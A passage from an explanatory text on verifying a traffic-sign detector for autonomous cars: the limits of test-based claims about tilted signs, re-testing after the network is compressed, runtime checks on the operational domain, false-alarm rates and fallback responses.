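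This claim is narrower than the original requirement. It allows some failures and does not cover angles between the half-degree steps or signs that lean while the background stays upright. To test leaning signs, the testers could photograph 300 real ones. If the detector labels all of them correctly, this supports a failure rate below 1% for leaning signs overall, at the tilts and in the conditions photographed, but not for each class separately.

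"The installed version" matters because developers often change a network after training it. In the example from Paterson and colleagues, the car's computer needs a lighter version with less precise weights, which may perform worse, so the developers repeat the verification on the car's hardware. A small change in the weights could matter most when two classes have nearly equal scores, so they should repeat the tilt tests as well as the test of overall accuracy.

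### Checks while the car is driving

The claim applies only while the car stays within the tested conditions, so the car must be able to detect when it has left them. EASA expects systems to monitor whether their inputs remain within the operational domain, in both the range and the distribution of each measured quantity. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) lists the related objective that a system should tolerate inputs inconsistent with its training inputs.

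Some checks are simple, such as measuring the car's roll with a motion sensor or detecting darkness with a light sensor. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that hands control back to the driver when the light falls below the level in its specification. The tilt of the sign is harder to measure. If the car rolls 8 degrees to the right and the signpost leans 15 degrees to the left, the sign appears tilted by 23 degrees in the camera image, although neither angle alone exceeds the limit. A separate program could estimate the total tilt from the edges of a triangular or rectangular sign, but not from the outline of a round one.

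Checking each quantity separately can also miss an untested combination. Rain, dusk and an 18-degree tilt may each be within the specification even if no test included all three. EASA notes that the allowed range of one quantity may depend on the value of another. The developers could therefore permit tilts of up to 20 degrees in daylight but only 10 degrees in rain at dusk, if they have not tested larger tilts in those conditions.

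The car can also check the detector's answers by tilting the camera image a few degrees in each direction and comparing the labels. Disagreement would suggest that the detector is unreliable for that image, but the labels could agree and still be wrong. Comparing successive frames helps with brief errors, such as those from a passing shadow. It helps less with errors caused by tilt, which hardly changes from one frame to the next.

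These checks also make mistakes. Suppose 2% of the signs that the car encounters are outside the tested range and the checks catch 95% of them. The checks would miss the other 5%, or 0.1% of all signs, and testing puts no limit on how often the detector fails on those. That 0.1% is as large as the highest overall failure rate that 3,000 trials without a failure would allow. Stricter checks would miss fewer signs but cause more false alarms. At 30 frames per second, a false alarm on 1% of frames would mean 18 alarms a minute, so the car would have to combine evidence from several frames before reacting.

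The developers also have to decide what the car does after a warning. Paterson and colleagues suggest switching to another component or mode of operation, depending on the risk. For a sign detector, this could mean using the speed limit from a map, slowing down or asking the driver to take over. A map may be out of date and a driver may react slowly, so the developers need to test these responses too.

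Some changes develop too slowly for a check on single images to detect. A country may introduce a new sign design, or a new car model may have its camera at a different height. Paterson and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing the safety requirements themselves while the system is in use. They cite a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose use revealed hazards the original analysis had missed. A carmaker could record the signs that trigger warnings, photograph more signs like them and run a new test before extending the claim to cover them.
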